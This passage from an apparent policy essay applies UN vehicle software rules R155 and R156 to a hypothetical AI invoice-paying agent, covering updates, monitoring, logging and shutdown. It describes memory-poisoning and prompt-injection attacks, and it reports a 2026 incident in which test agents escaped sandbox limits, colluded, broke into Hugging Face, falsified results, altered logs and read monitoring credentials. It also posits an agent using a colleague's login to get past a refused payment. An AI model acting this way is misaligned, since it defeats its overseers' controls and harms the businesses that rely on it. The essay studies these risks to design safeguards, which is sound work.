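The company can replace that assumption with a limit that it controls. Suppose its software shows employees only ten requests to change bank details each month and holds the rest in a queue. Employees then see at most 120 fraudulent requests a year, however many attackers send, and at the 0.5% approval rate the expected loss is at most €4,500. An attacker could flood the queue and delay genuine changes, but the company can recover from annoying a supplier with a month's delay more easily than from a theft.

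The 0.5% approval rate still depends on the attackers' skill. A new trick that fooled employees 10% of the time would bring the expected loss back to €90,000, even with the queue. Here, evidence from testers who adapt has to replace evidence from past use. Safe makers have long relied on such tests. A safe's rating may record that it withstood skilled testers with specified tools for 30 minutes, but it doesn't measure how many burglars will try. The rating for the employees' check should likewise list the tricks the testers used, how long they had, and when the result expires.

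The company can also decide in advance what it will do if a defeater appears. It could stop accepting changes of bank details as soon as the second check finds one false account. At ten false requests a month and a 10% success rate, attackers would get about one false account a month onto the records. If the second check found the first one within 30 days, the company would typically lose €5,000 to €10,000 before it stopped, instead of €90,000 over the year. R185 similarly links the safety case to monitoring by requiring manufacturers to revise their description of the hazards using what they learn in service.

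Safety cases can still be made for agents that face deliberate attackers as well as accidents, but the attackers change which evidence should matter most. A claim enforced by the payment program will hold even against an unfamiliar attacker, provided that the program is correct and the attacker can't change it. A claim about how the model or an employee usually responds needs recent tests by capable attackers and a limit on the damage if it proves false. An authority should refuse a case that rests mainly on the agent's good record.

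## Controlling updates

A safety case describes one version of a product, and its evidence may no longer hold after an update. R156, the UN regulation on software updates, addresses this problem for vehicles. Its original text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the processes by which it prepares, records and delivers updates, and then an approval for each vehicle type. The certificate lasts up to three years, as under R155. If it expires, existing approvals stay valid, whereas expiry under R155 puts them in question.

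### One steering update from start to finish

Kai Frederik Zastrow of the car maker Stellantis presented a worked example at a UN symposium. Zastrow (2021), in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, follows new software that affects compliance with UN Regulation No. 79, on steering. Suppose the software changes how strongly the lane-keeping assistance turns the wheel. Under R156, the update would go through these steps:

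1. The manufacturer identifies the old and new software versions and the hardware they run on. For each version it keeps integrity validation data, such as a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It works out which other systems depend on the steering software and lists the cars that should receive the update.
3. It checks the update against the last known hardware and software of those cars.
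4. It decides whether the update affects an approved system. It has to consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the approval.
5. If the approval is affected, as in Zastrow's example, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which either accepts that the type still complies or asks for a new test report. When the authority extends the approval, the manufacturer changes the RX software identification number (RXSWIN), in which X stands for the number of the regulation. Here R79SWIN 0023 becomes R79SWIN 0024. A register lists the software versions behind each number.
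6. The manufacturer protects the update against tampering, usually with a digital signature that the car checks.
7. It makes information available to the user about the update's purpose, what it changes, how long it will take, which functions will be unavailable meanwhile, and how to install it safely.
8. The car installs the update only if it has enough power to finish and to recover from a failure. If installation could be unsafe on the road, the manufacturer must make sure that nobody can drive the car until it is over.
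9. If the installation fails or stops partway, the car restores the previous version or enters a safe state, a way of operating that carries no unreasonable risk. The user can find out whether the update succeeded.

The detailed rules in the last three steps apply to updates sent wirelessly. The sixth step would have stopped the attackers who replaced the software on the Jeep's second chip, which had no signature check.

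The manufacturer makes the decision in step 4, so if it wrongly concludes that an update does not affect the approval, the authority may never learn of the change. R156 therefore requires the authority to check the manufacturer's decisions periodically, especially decisions not to notify it, though the authority may check only a sample. The manufacturer must keep a record of every update, including whether it sought approval. This arrangement works if engineers can tell what an update affects.

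### The 01 series of amendments

Under the original R156, a manufacturer did not have to store an RXSWIN on the vehicle and could instead declare to the authority which software versions belonged to which approvals. The first major revision, the 01 series of amendments, introduces requirements for using the RXSWIN, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) made the revision binding from 4 June 2026 on countries that apply R156. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), certificates must now name the series they were assessed under because a manufacturer may have to change its management system to meet the new requirements.

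Parts of the revision remain open to interpretation. According to a task force paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, updates to registered vehicles require an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update process, except approvals for systems that the manufacturer does not plan to update.

The individual vehicle regulations also need matching provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add them to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. GRVA considered the plan in September 2026 and will return to it at its next session. One provision would let a manufacturer seek a new approval that separates the software on cars already registered from the software on new cars. When a regulation becomes stricter or the hardware changes during production, an older car may still need updates but be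 unable to run the newest version.

In November 2025, WP.29 adopted wording for its general resolution on vehicle construction under which the manufacturer must give the testing firm enough information to identify all the hardware and software that influenced a test. This information goes in an appendix to the test report. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) gives software versions and system parameters as examples. A hijacking test needs the same appendix, because a hijacking rate measured with one set of instructions and tools may not hold for another.

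ISO 24089, a 2023 standard on software update engineering, gives manufacturers more detail. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest standard to R156. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) refers to ISO 24089 when explaining how to demonstrate compliance, but the guidance is not mandatory.

### Which changes to the invoice agent are updates

R156 defines software broadly, as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction". It defines an update more narrowly, as a package used to upgrade software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. This difference matters a great deal for the invoice agent, though it hardly matters in a car, where most changes to the software that controls the vehicle arrive as packages.

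| Part of the agent | Example of a change | Software? | Update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The builder switches to the developer's newest model | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions | The builder adds a rule about credit notes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissions | The finance department raises the €5,000 limit | Yes | Probably, as a change of configuration |
| Tool descriptions | A tool's supplier rewords what the tool does | Yes | Only if the builder releases the new wording; not if the agent fetches it directly |
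| Retrieved documents | A supplier sends an invoice | Arguably, as digital data | No |
| Memory | The agent notes a supplier's new contact | Arguably, as digital data | No |

Rules for agents should treat the first four as updates however they arrive. Rewording a tool description can change what the agent does as much as adding a line to its instructions, so the rules should cover both. Documents have to count as inputs, because nobody could approve 2,000 messages a month as software changes. Memory falls between updates and inputs, because the agent writes it during ordinary work but a note can influence decisions for months.

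The invoice agent could have its own version of the RXSWIN, a number that changes whenever an update affects the approval. The register for that number would list the model version, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the permitted range of settings. The builder can calculate hashes for everything except the model, which stays on the developer's servers. For the model, the builder has to trust the developer's version label, so the developer should promise that a dated label will always mean the same model with the same filters around it. Using a label such as "latest" should disqualify an agent from approval, because the developer could change the model while every entry in the builder's register stayed the same.

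### Poisoned memory

An attacker can change the original invoice agent's behaviour without changing anything in that register. Suppose the agent reads an email on 10 January with a hidden instruction to remember that a certain supplier's invoices are already approved and need no order. The agent saves this as a note. On 1 February, an invoice arrives in that supplier's name, with the attacker's account number and no hidden text. The agent consults its notes and pays the invoice.

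A classifier that screens the February email finds no planted instruction, because the instruction came three weeks earlier. The standing instructions and tool descriptions match their hashes, and the model's version label is unchanged. Nobody has released a package, so there is no signature to check and nothing to approve. An auditor who compared the agent with its approved description on 9 January and 2 February would get the same result both times.

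In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac computers. A malicious web page or document planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory, which made the app send the user's conversations, including ones started later, to a server that Rehberger controlled. OpenAI closed the route the app used to send out the data.

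Companies have since tried something similar for marketing. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, so that a user's assistant would remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. This figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants later gave biased advice.

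R156's recovery step would not help much either. If the builder restored last month's model and instructions, the false note would still be in the agent's memory. The company could restore a backup of the memory, but if it discovered the attack on 21 March, going back to 9 January would also erase 70 days of useful notes. The company would do better to record the source of each note, so that it could delete only those that came from the attacker's email. The agent may also have written further notes after reading the false one, so the record must also include which earlier notes were in the agent's context when it wrote each new one.

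Prevention is simpler. An employee could approve any note that changes how the agent treats a supplier, and other notes could expire after, say, 90 days. In the redesigned agent, the payment program doesn't use notes, so a poisoned note can't redirect money. It could still mislead an employee who asks the agent about a supplier.

### Whether earlier test results still apply

The R156 question in step 4, whether earlier test results still apply, is the hardest to answer for an agent. With the steering update, engineers can find every function that uses the changed setting and retest it. If the messages between the steering and brake units are unchanged, they have good reason to think the brake tests still apply. They know where to look for connections, though they sometimes miss one.

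Retraining a model changes a very large number of its internal values together. No list connects particular values with particular behaviours, so training meant to improve one skill can alter another that seems unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, none of which mentioned ethics or people. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The training data was deliberately bad and the researchers chose questions that brought out the effect, so ordinary retraining should seldom do so much damage. But an engineer tracing the change would have looked at the code the model wrote, and most of the harm was in its answers to other questions.

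The best-known regression in a released product came from an update to the same model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The update made the model excessively flattering. It praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

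OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

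R156's duty to restore the previous version would not have applied here, because it covers a "failed or interrupted" update and this one installed successfully. A rule for agents would need a second trigger based on behaviour, such as a hijacking rate above the approved limit. Someone would also have to measure that rate after the release.

A model's resistance to attack can also change between versions. In April 2025 the security testing firm SplxAI compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in about 1,000 simulated cases and found that the newer model strayed from its task and allowed deliberate misuse more often. SplxAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions closely but handles vague ones less well, so instructions written for the old model left gaps when used with the new one. The firm sells such tests, and most of the misuse it simulated came from the user rather than from planted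 text. The builder of the invoice agent may therefore have to rewrite and retest the agent's instructions whenever it changes the model.

More recent changes have mostly been improvements. In the Gray Swan attacks described earlier, attackers succeeded far less often against GPT-6 Astra than against its predecessor. But even an improvement makes old test results obsolete, and a lower overall success rate can hide new weaknesses. Suppose an update halves the number of successful test attacks from 20 in 1,000 to 10, but 6 of those 10 had failed against the old version. Testers should therefore run the same attacks on both versions and report how many succeed only on the new one, as well as the overall rates.

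### Handling a new model version

The builder can avoid most surprises by pinning the agent to one dated model version. This applies the principle of freezing a model before deployment. The builder then decides when the model changes and has a tested version to return to. But a pinned model keeps its weaknesses while attackers learn more about them, and developers eventually withdraw old models. A builder that has skipped several versions may then have to accept all the changes at once, by the developer's deadline.

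Full retesting answers the question under R156 directly, by replacing the old results. After a model change, the builder would have to remeasure the hijacking rates, how accurately the model extracts invoice fields, and how many genuine invoices it rejects. It wouldn't need to retest the payment program, because that is separate software that the new model can't alter, so it will give the same results as before. Another advantage of keeping payment rules outside the model is therefore that most of an agent's approval can remain valid after a model change, if most of its protection is in ordinary software.

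If the remaining tests take three weeks, a builder could keep up with a developer that released three versions in five months, as Anthropic did with Fable. The builder would struggle if the developer changed the model every two weeks.

Staged release means giving the new version to a few customers first. It limits the damage from a bad update, but it is a weak test of security. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 companies that use the original invoice agent receive the new model for half a month. At 20 attacks a month each, they face 100 attacks in total. If 1% of attacks succeed, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10 companies makes a false payment. Even if one does, somebody has to notice it before the half month ends.

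A rise to 5% would be easier to detect, since the chance of seeing no false payment would be below 1%. But attackers may not yet have adapted to the new model, in which case the builder would learn little from the early customers about what will happen after the full release. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users likewise did not reveal that GPT-4o had become worse. The builder should hide its own test attacks in the early customers' mail and use the staged release mainly to limit losses.

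US medical regulators offer a way to avoid a new approval for every version. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024, a plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application if it follows the protocol and the device passes the tests. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

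A plan for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Change | Condition for release without a new approval |
|---|---|
| New model version from the same developer | At most 4 successful hijackings in 2,000 trials by independent testers; at most 2% of genuine invoices wrongly rejected |
| New wording in the instructions | The same tests, because wording can change how the model responds to attacks |
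| Lower payment limit, or removal of a tool | A check that the restriction works; immediate release |
| New tool, higher limit or new source of outside text | Not covered; the builder must apply for approval |

R156 has no such procedure, and the authority considers each notified change after the manufacturer has defined it. That suits cars reasonably well, but an agent's model may change several times a year. An authority that had to examine every version would either delay them all or stop examining them closely.

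The medical model has a weakness when applied to hijacking. Testers can evaluate a device that reads X-rays on a fixed set of images with known diagnoses, because the images do not adapt to the device. If an agent's plan named a fixed set of attacks, developers could train their models on those attacks, and the test would become easier to pass each time without the agent becoming safer. The plan should instead require testers to devise new attacks for each version, under the kind of test protocol described earlier, and require the builder to report every version that failed.

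### Patching quickly or testing first

Delaying an update that fixes a known weakness is dangerous. Suppose somebody publishes an attack that works on the original invoice agent 10% of the time, and the developer offers a new model that resists it. Full testing would take three weeks, and the agent would receive about 14 attacks in that time. If all of them used the published method and the company lost €5,000 to each successful attack, it would lose 14 × 10% × €5,000 = €7,000 on average during testing.

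Installing the new model at once is also risky, because it may have an unnoticed weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a weakness that lets half of all attacks succeed, and that the model otherwise stops every attack. The loss over three weeks would be €35,000 in the bad case, or €1,750 on average. On these figures, the company should install the model first and test it afterwards. If the published attack worked only 1% of the time, waiting would cost €700 and the company should test first. The two choices cost the same on average when the published attack succeeds 2.5% of the time.

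The 5% is a guess, and a real company would have little evidence for any particular number. The builder also faces a different calculation, because a bad patch would affect all 1,000 customers at once and could cost €35 million. Sending the patch to 100 of them first would cut the possible loss to €3.5 million, but leave the other 900 exposed to the published attack.

Returning to an older model is not automatically safe either. Its tests may have expired, and it may have weaknesses that the newer version fixed. Attackers of ordinary software sometimes exploit this by tricking a device into installing an old version that is correctly signed but easy to break into. The builder should keep a list of versions it will no longer restore.

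A better option is for the company to withdraw the agent's permission to pay and have employees approve every invoice until the tests are finished. This is the agent's equivalent of a safe state, in which it can still read invoices and prepare payments. At the 50 hours a month estimated earlier, three weeks of checking would take 35 hours. If an hour costs €40, the total is €1,400, less than the average loss from waiting or from installing the untested patch, as long as the employees catch the false invoices.

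This restriction can take effect immediately because ordinary software enforces it. Engineers can trace what the software does and confirm within minutes that the payment system rejects the agent's requests. The redesigned agent usually doesn't need the restriction, because an email that fools the model can't determine where the money goes. The builder can then take the full three weeks to test the new version.

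## Detecting attacks and responding after release

An update can fix only a weakness that somebody has found, so R155 requires manufacturers to keep looking for weaknesses after they sell a car. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires continual monitoring that includes vehicles after their first registration. Manufacturers must be able to detect attacks, threats and weaknesses from vehicle data and logs. Each vehicle type must also have measures that detect and prevent attacks and give investigators enough data to analyse both attempted and successful attacks.

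The manufacturer reports its findings to the authority at least once a year and confirms that its protections still work. The authority must check the report and, where necessary, require the manufacturer to fix a protection that has become ineffective. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. Unlike some other laws, R155 sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting an attack.

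### How a vehicle security operations centre works

R155 doesn't specify how to organise the monitoring. Manufacturers have set up vehicle security operations centres (VSOCs), which collect security events from a whole fleet and compare them with information such as service records and reports of new attacks.

A car can't send the centre everything it records, because its control units have little storage and its connection is limited. Yekta, Loza and colleagues (2025), in *From ECU to VSOC*, worked out what to send about diagnostic messages, which mechanics use to test and reprogram control units. They propose logging three kinds of event:

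- a request that is malformed or arrives in the wrong circumstances, for example at high speed
- the use of a critical function, such as rewriting memory, even when the control unit allows it
- a message that comes from an unexpected source or in an unexpected order

If the Jeep attackers had sent their diagnostic messages while the car was moving fast enough for most control units to ignore them, the attempt would have produced an event of the first kind.

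Each log entry contains the function requested, any error code and a few other details. When someone writes data to a control unit, the entry contains a hash of the data instead of the data itself. Logging full messages could overload a small control unit, and sending them to the centre could expose confidential information.

Most logged events are harmless. Diagnostic requests occasionally fail in normal use, so the centre raises an alert only if failures exceed a set number within a set time. If a car reports that someone has rewritten a unit's memory, the centre can check whether the car was due for a service. Yekta and colleagues compared their methods with a list of 53 attack techniques and found that the methods covered almost all of them. This comparison shows that the right data would be available, but doesn't measure how many real attacks a centre would catch or how many false alarms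 it would raise.

Operations centres are also slow. *REACT* (2024), which proposes an in-vehicle system for responding to attacks, concludes that a centre is unlikely to respond in near real time, because each car can accumulate terabytes of data and people have to analyse an attack before choosing a response. A centre monitoring the invoice agent would have the same problem, because the agent can pay a false invoice in seconds.

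### What to log for the invoice agent

An operations centre for the invoice agent would need the following records.

| Event | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Input | Sender or web address, time, a hash of the content, and where the company keeps the full copy |
| Model call | Model version, hashes of the instructions and tool descriptions, the inputs used, and the reply |
| Tool call | Tool, login, details of the request, and result |
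| Refused action | The rule that blocked it, and what the agent tried next |
| Approval | Who approved it, what the screen showed them, and how long they took |
| Change of settings | Old and new values, who made the change, and which safeguards were on |

Every log entry for one invoice should carry the same task number. An investigator can then start from a suspicious payment and find each piece of text that was in the model's input before the payment. If the agent used a note from its memory, the investigator should be able to trace the note to the email it came from.

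The ordinary software around the model should write these entries, because a hijacked model may produce a false record of its actions. R155 lists the unauthorised deletion or manipulation of event logs as a threat and requires access control against it. For the agent, this means storing the log where none of the agent's logins can alter it.

A single invoice with an unfamiliar account number is a poor reason for an alert, since genuine suppliers change banks. A useful alert would combine several events, for example:

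> Four suppliers sent invoices this week with the same new account number, which matches none of their records. No money has left, and the software has blocked changes to these suppliers' bank details. Someone needs to phone each supplier before 5 p.m., using the number already on file.

The employee can see what happened, what the software has already done and what to do next. The builder can look for the same pattern across all 1,000 customers. If mismatched invoices at forty of them listed the same account number, that would be strong evidence of fraud, even though a single mismatched invoice would attract little attention at each company.

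### False alarms in 2,000 messages a month

Suppose a classifier screens the agent's 2,000 monthly messages, of which 20 contain attacks and 1,980 are genuine. It catches 90% of the attacks, or 18 a month. The number of false alerts depends on how often it flags genuine messages. The table is based on an assumed six minutes for an employee to check each alert.

| Genuine messages flagged | False alerts a month | Real alerts a month | Share of alerts that are real | Checking time |
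|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 18 | 15% | 11.7 hours |
| 1% | about 20 | 18 | 48% | 3.8 hours |
| 0.1% | about 2 | 18 | 90% | 2.0 hours |

If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages, more than half of its alerts are false alarms. One company could manage the 3.8 hours a month needed to check its alerts. A builder that checked the alerts for all 1,000 customers would need about 3,780 hours a month, or roughly 24 full-time employees.

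Most of the real alerts would also concern attacks that failed. At the 1% success rate assumed for the original agent, 0.2 attacks succeed each month. If the classifier catches 90% of those too, the employee sees an alert about a successful hijacking only once every five or six months, or about one alert in 210. People who open that many alerts without finding a theft are likely to start closing them unread.

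Combining two signals reduces false alerts. In the redesigned agent, about 50 genuine invoices a month fail the payment program's check against orders and supplier records. If the company raises an urgent alert only when an invoice fails this check and the classifier also flags the message, it would expect 50 × 1% = 0.5 false alerts a month. The 18 false invoices that the classifier catches would still raise alerts, so about 97% of alerts would be real. The two false invoices that the classifier misses would go to an employee as ordinary mismatches, and the program would not pay them.

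This calculation assumes that attackers have not adapted to the classifier and that the classifier is no more likely to flag a genuine mismatch than any other genuine message. A supplier's genuine announcement of a new bank account may look a lot like an attack, so the company should measure the rate on its own mail.

### Who responds, and how quickly

The software should first hold the suspicious payment and any related change of bank details. An employee at the deployer then decides whether the invoice is genuine. The builder checks whether other customers have received the same attack and can suspend a tool for all of them. If the attack exploited the model, the builder sends the attack text to the model developer, which can train a later version to resist it.

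The company could base R155's "reasonable timeframe" for fixing a serious weakness on how fast it might lose money. In the earlier example of a published attack that works 10% of the time, the original agent loses an average of €7,000 in three weeks, or about €330 a day. A company willing to lose €1,000 has three days to remove the weakness. But if thirty false invoices arrive together, the agent could pay out €150,000 within minutes. The deadline for stopping payments must therefore be much shorter than the deadline for fixing the model.

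### Privacy

R155 requires monitoring to respect the privacy rights of car owners and drivers, particularly regarding consent. Consent is harder to apply to the invoice agent, because much of the data in its logs concerns suppliers' staff who never chose to use the agent. Attackers would also refuse consent if that kept their emails out of the log.

The company can protect privacy better by limiting what leaves its own systems. The mailbox already holds the full emails, so the log needs only a hash and a pointer for each one. The builder receives event data, and gets an email's text only when an employee releases it for an investigation. The investigator needs the text because a hash can show whether an email has changed, but not whether it contains a hidden instruction.

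Account numbers matched across customers need more than a plain hash, because there are few enough possible numbers that someone could hash them all and work out which one an entry refers to. The customers' software should therefore mix a secret key into the hash, and the service that compares the results should not have that key.

The company must also decide how long to keep the full text. In the earlier example of poisoned memory, the company did not discover the 10 January email until 21 March, so deleting emails after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. Keeping them for 90 days would have been enough in that case, but an attacker who knew the limit could wait longer. The company should keep the source of a note for as long as the agent can use the note. Recording how long employees spend on approvals is a form of staff monitoring, so they should know about it. The company should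 use the figures to find rushed checks, not to reward speed.

### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

An automated car that can no longer drive safely should slow down, move to the side of the road if it can, stop and warn other drivers. Cutting its power in the middle lane would be dangerous. In the invoice agent's safe state, the agent reads invoices and prepares payments, and employees approve the payments. Switching off its model halfway through a task doesn't put it in that state.

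Suppose the agent is paying 12 invoices when an alert arrives. The bank has confirmed five payments, two requests have gone out without a reply, and the software hasn't sent the other five. If someone restarts the task from the beginning, the company could pay as many as seven invoices twice and lose up to €35,000 until it recovers the money. Ordinary software should stop the agent in this order:

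1. Block new tool calls, so that the model can't start anything else.
2. Cancel the five unsent payments.
3. Use a separate login to ask the bank about the two uncertain payments, without sending them again. Each request should carry a unique reference, so that the bank can reject a duplicate.
4. Withdraw the agent's passwords, keys and open sessions, including any it has passed to other tools.
5. Record the confirmed payments in the accounting system.
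6. Save the log and a copy of the agent's memory, and give a named employee the list of unfinished tasks.

If the alert suggests that someone has stolen a key, the fourth step should come first. A company should rehearse the procedure, because a login that someone forgets to revoke may keep working for months.

The invoice agent can stop without its model, whereas a car needs working steering and brakes to reach the side of the road. Cleanup shouldn't rely on the model either, because an attacker may control it. A parked car usually does no further harm, but a stopped agent may have left behind a scheduled payment or an open session that another program can still use, and the bank may be unable to reverse a payment it has already made.

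Attackers could set off alarms on purpose to keep the agent shut down. This would take up employees' time, so the software should first restrict only the suppliers or tools involved, then stop the whole agent if the problem appears elsewhere.

### An incident without an attacker

R155's annex lists threats from outsiders and disloyal staff, as well as mistakes such as software bugs and accidental data sharing by administrators. But it has no entry for a component that looks for weaknesses and exploits them without an attacker's involvement. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why a list for AI agents needs such an entry.

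OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person had directed them to do so.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test would score them. They spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily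 on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so some of their figures are estimates.

Impossible tasks seem to have been part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the incident as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims their developers did not intend) as of security.

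The incident is weak evidence that an ordinary invoice agent would break into anything, because the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products and their assigned tasks involved hacking. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. But the incident shows that security assessors can't assume every harmful action starts with an attacker.

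A manufacturer that ignored this kind of risk might still violate R155, because the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident. But an authority that checks an assessment against the annex may never ask about the risk.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent might be an instruction to clear every invoice by the end of the month. If the payment program refuses one, the agent might look for another way to pay it, such as using a colleague's login from an old email. A filter for planted instructions would not detect this, because nobody planted any. The log entry for a refused action therefore includes what the agent tried next. The builder should also count the task as finished when the agent passes an invoice to an employee. OpenAI has similarly begun rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken.

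### Warnings that nobody acted on

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed an agent using a message board in late May, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to the message board and then decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected system, which cleared the message board, but the people leading the response didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. The tests resumed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later.

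OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. The events of June also suggest that an alert is of little use unless the recipient knows what it means and has clear grounds for stopping the work.

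OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would suit the invoice agent, which handles 500 invoices a month, or about three per working hour. Pausing it for half an hour would delay one or two invoices, while waiting for proof of an attack could do far more harm.

The incident is also a reason to keep logs out of an agent's reach. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified results, although all the cases they saw were small. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents altered some activity logs, but the investigators didn't see them change the master record. Axios reports that the agents could read credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. If a company stores such credentials where its agent can find them, it can't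 be sure that its alerts will keep working.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's list of what investigators need to know after such an incident, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed and whether copies of a model worked together. The invoice agent's log would record the first two. To find out the others, the builder would need to keep any reasoning text that the developer makes available and compare logs across customers.

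### Treating agents as insider risks

One proposal is to treat an AI agent as an insider risk, like an employee with powerful access who could make a serious mistake or come under someone else's control. R155 already lists the abuse of privileges by staff, though the only protection it gives is to apply security controls that minimise the risk. A builder could extend this entry to agents and use familiar controls. The agent would get its own login, access only to what its task requires, and no power to approve its own work. Someone would have the authority to cut off its access at any time.

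The main benefit is that the company can limit the damage without first knowing why an agent has gone wrong. The same payment rule works whether an attacker has hijacked the model through an email, training has given it a harmful tendency, or it has misread an invoice.

Some controls on employees won't work as well on agents. Fear of dismissal or prosecution may deter an employee, but a company can't count on it to deter an agent. Companies also divide sensitive jobs between two people so that a thief would have to persuade a colleague to help. In the July incident, hundreds of agents cooperated even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent sent it a message to go. Some agents refused to take part, so a second agent may still catch some problems. But approval of a new bank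 account should come from a person or from fixed rules, not from another agent.

### Products that nobody supports

R155's monitoring duties could last for decades after production ends. Germany raised the need for lifetime provisions while the regulation was still a draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May 2026, it asked about the legal basis for the monitoring duties, which authority the provisions address, and manufacturers that close, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*. The UN task force's draft mandate runs until November 2029 and covers software updates after registration, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of it doesn't mention an end to security support.

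The VDA, the German car manufacturers' trade association, argued in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025) that providing cybersecurity support for every car until it is scrapped is impossible in practice. A manufacturer has to choose the hardware before it knows what future attacks will look like, and suppliers of standard software usually offer security support only for a limited time. The VDA proposes that manufacturers set their own end dates for support, with different periods for driving functions, parts with online connections, and optional online services. After those dates, manufacturers would only have to follow reports about the product in general.

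The technical problem is real, but a manufacturer that chose its own end date for support would have a reason to choose an early one. An authority could set a minimum period and require manufacturers to state the date before sale. The UN's guidance on R155, which the VDA quotes, also lets a manufacturer's processes include disconnecting non-mandatory functions when support ends. An old car without its mobile connection would lose some services, but strangers could no longer attack it through that connection.

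Unlike an unsupported car, which keeps running, an AI model hosted on the developer's servers stops as soon as the developer switches it off. Nobody can hijack the model after that, but every agent that depends on it stops too, perhaps halfway through a payment. The developer should therefore announce the shutdown date well in advance, and the builder should test a replacement or move the agent to its safe state before then.

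If the builder closes, the agent may keep working with nobody watching for attacks. To prepare for this, the builder could have the agent's software check each month for a signed confirmation that support continues. After two missed confirmations, the software would withdraw the agent's permission to pay and send every invoice to an employee. A temporary fault at the builder wouldn't stop the agent at once, and customers could still pay their bills even if the builder closed permanently.

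Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. The developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them, and an attacker can practise on an identical copy for as long as the model exists. The developer can still publish newly discovered weaknesses and say how long it will keep doing so. A builder that puts such a model into the invoice agent can contact its customers, so it should take over monitoring for attacks and responding to them.

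If the developer closes, a builder that has the files can also keep the model running and even retrain it, given enough skill and money, which isn't possible with a hosted model.

Some companies will download a model and connect it to their accounts themselves. Each such company is both builder and deployer, and it may be the only party that knows the agent exists. A duty to monitor the agent would have to fall on that company from the day it gave the model access to its money.

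## Choosing between approval, self-declaration and voluntary standards

Car makers take the duties described so far, from the audit to monitoring after release, seriously because they may be unable to sell their cars if they neglect them. A legislature could enforce the same duties on AI agents less strictly. It could let builders declare that they comply, then act against those whose products turn out to be unsafe, or it could publish a standard that companies are free to ignore. Car makers already work under all three arrangements, depending on where they sell.

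### Who checks, when and at whose cost

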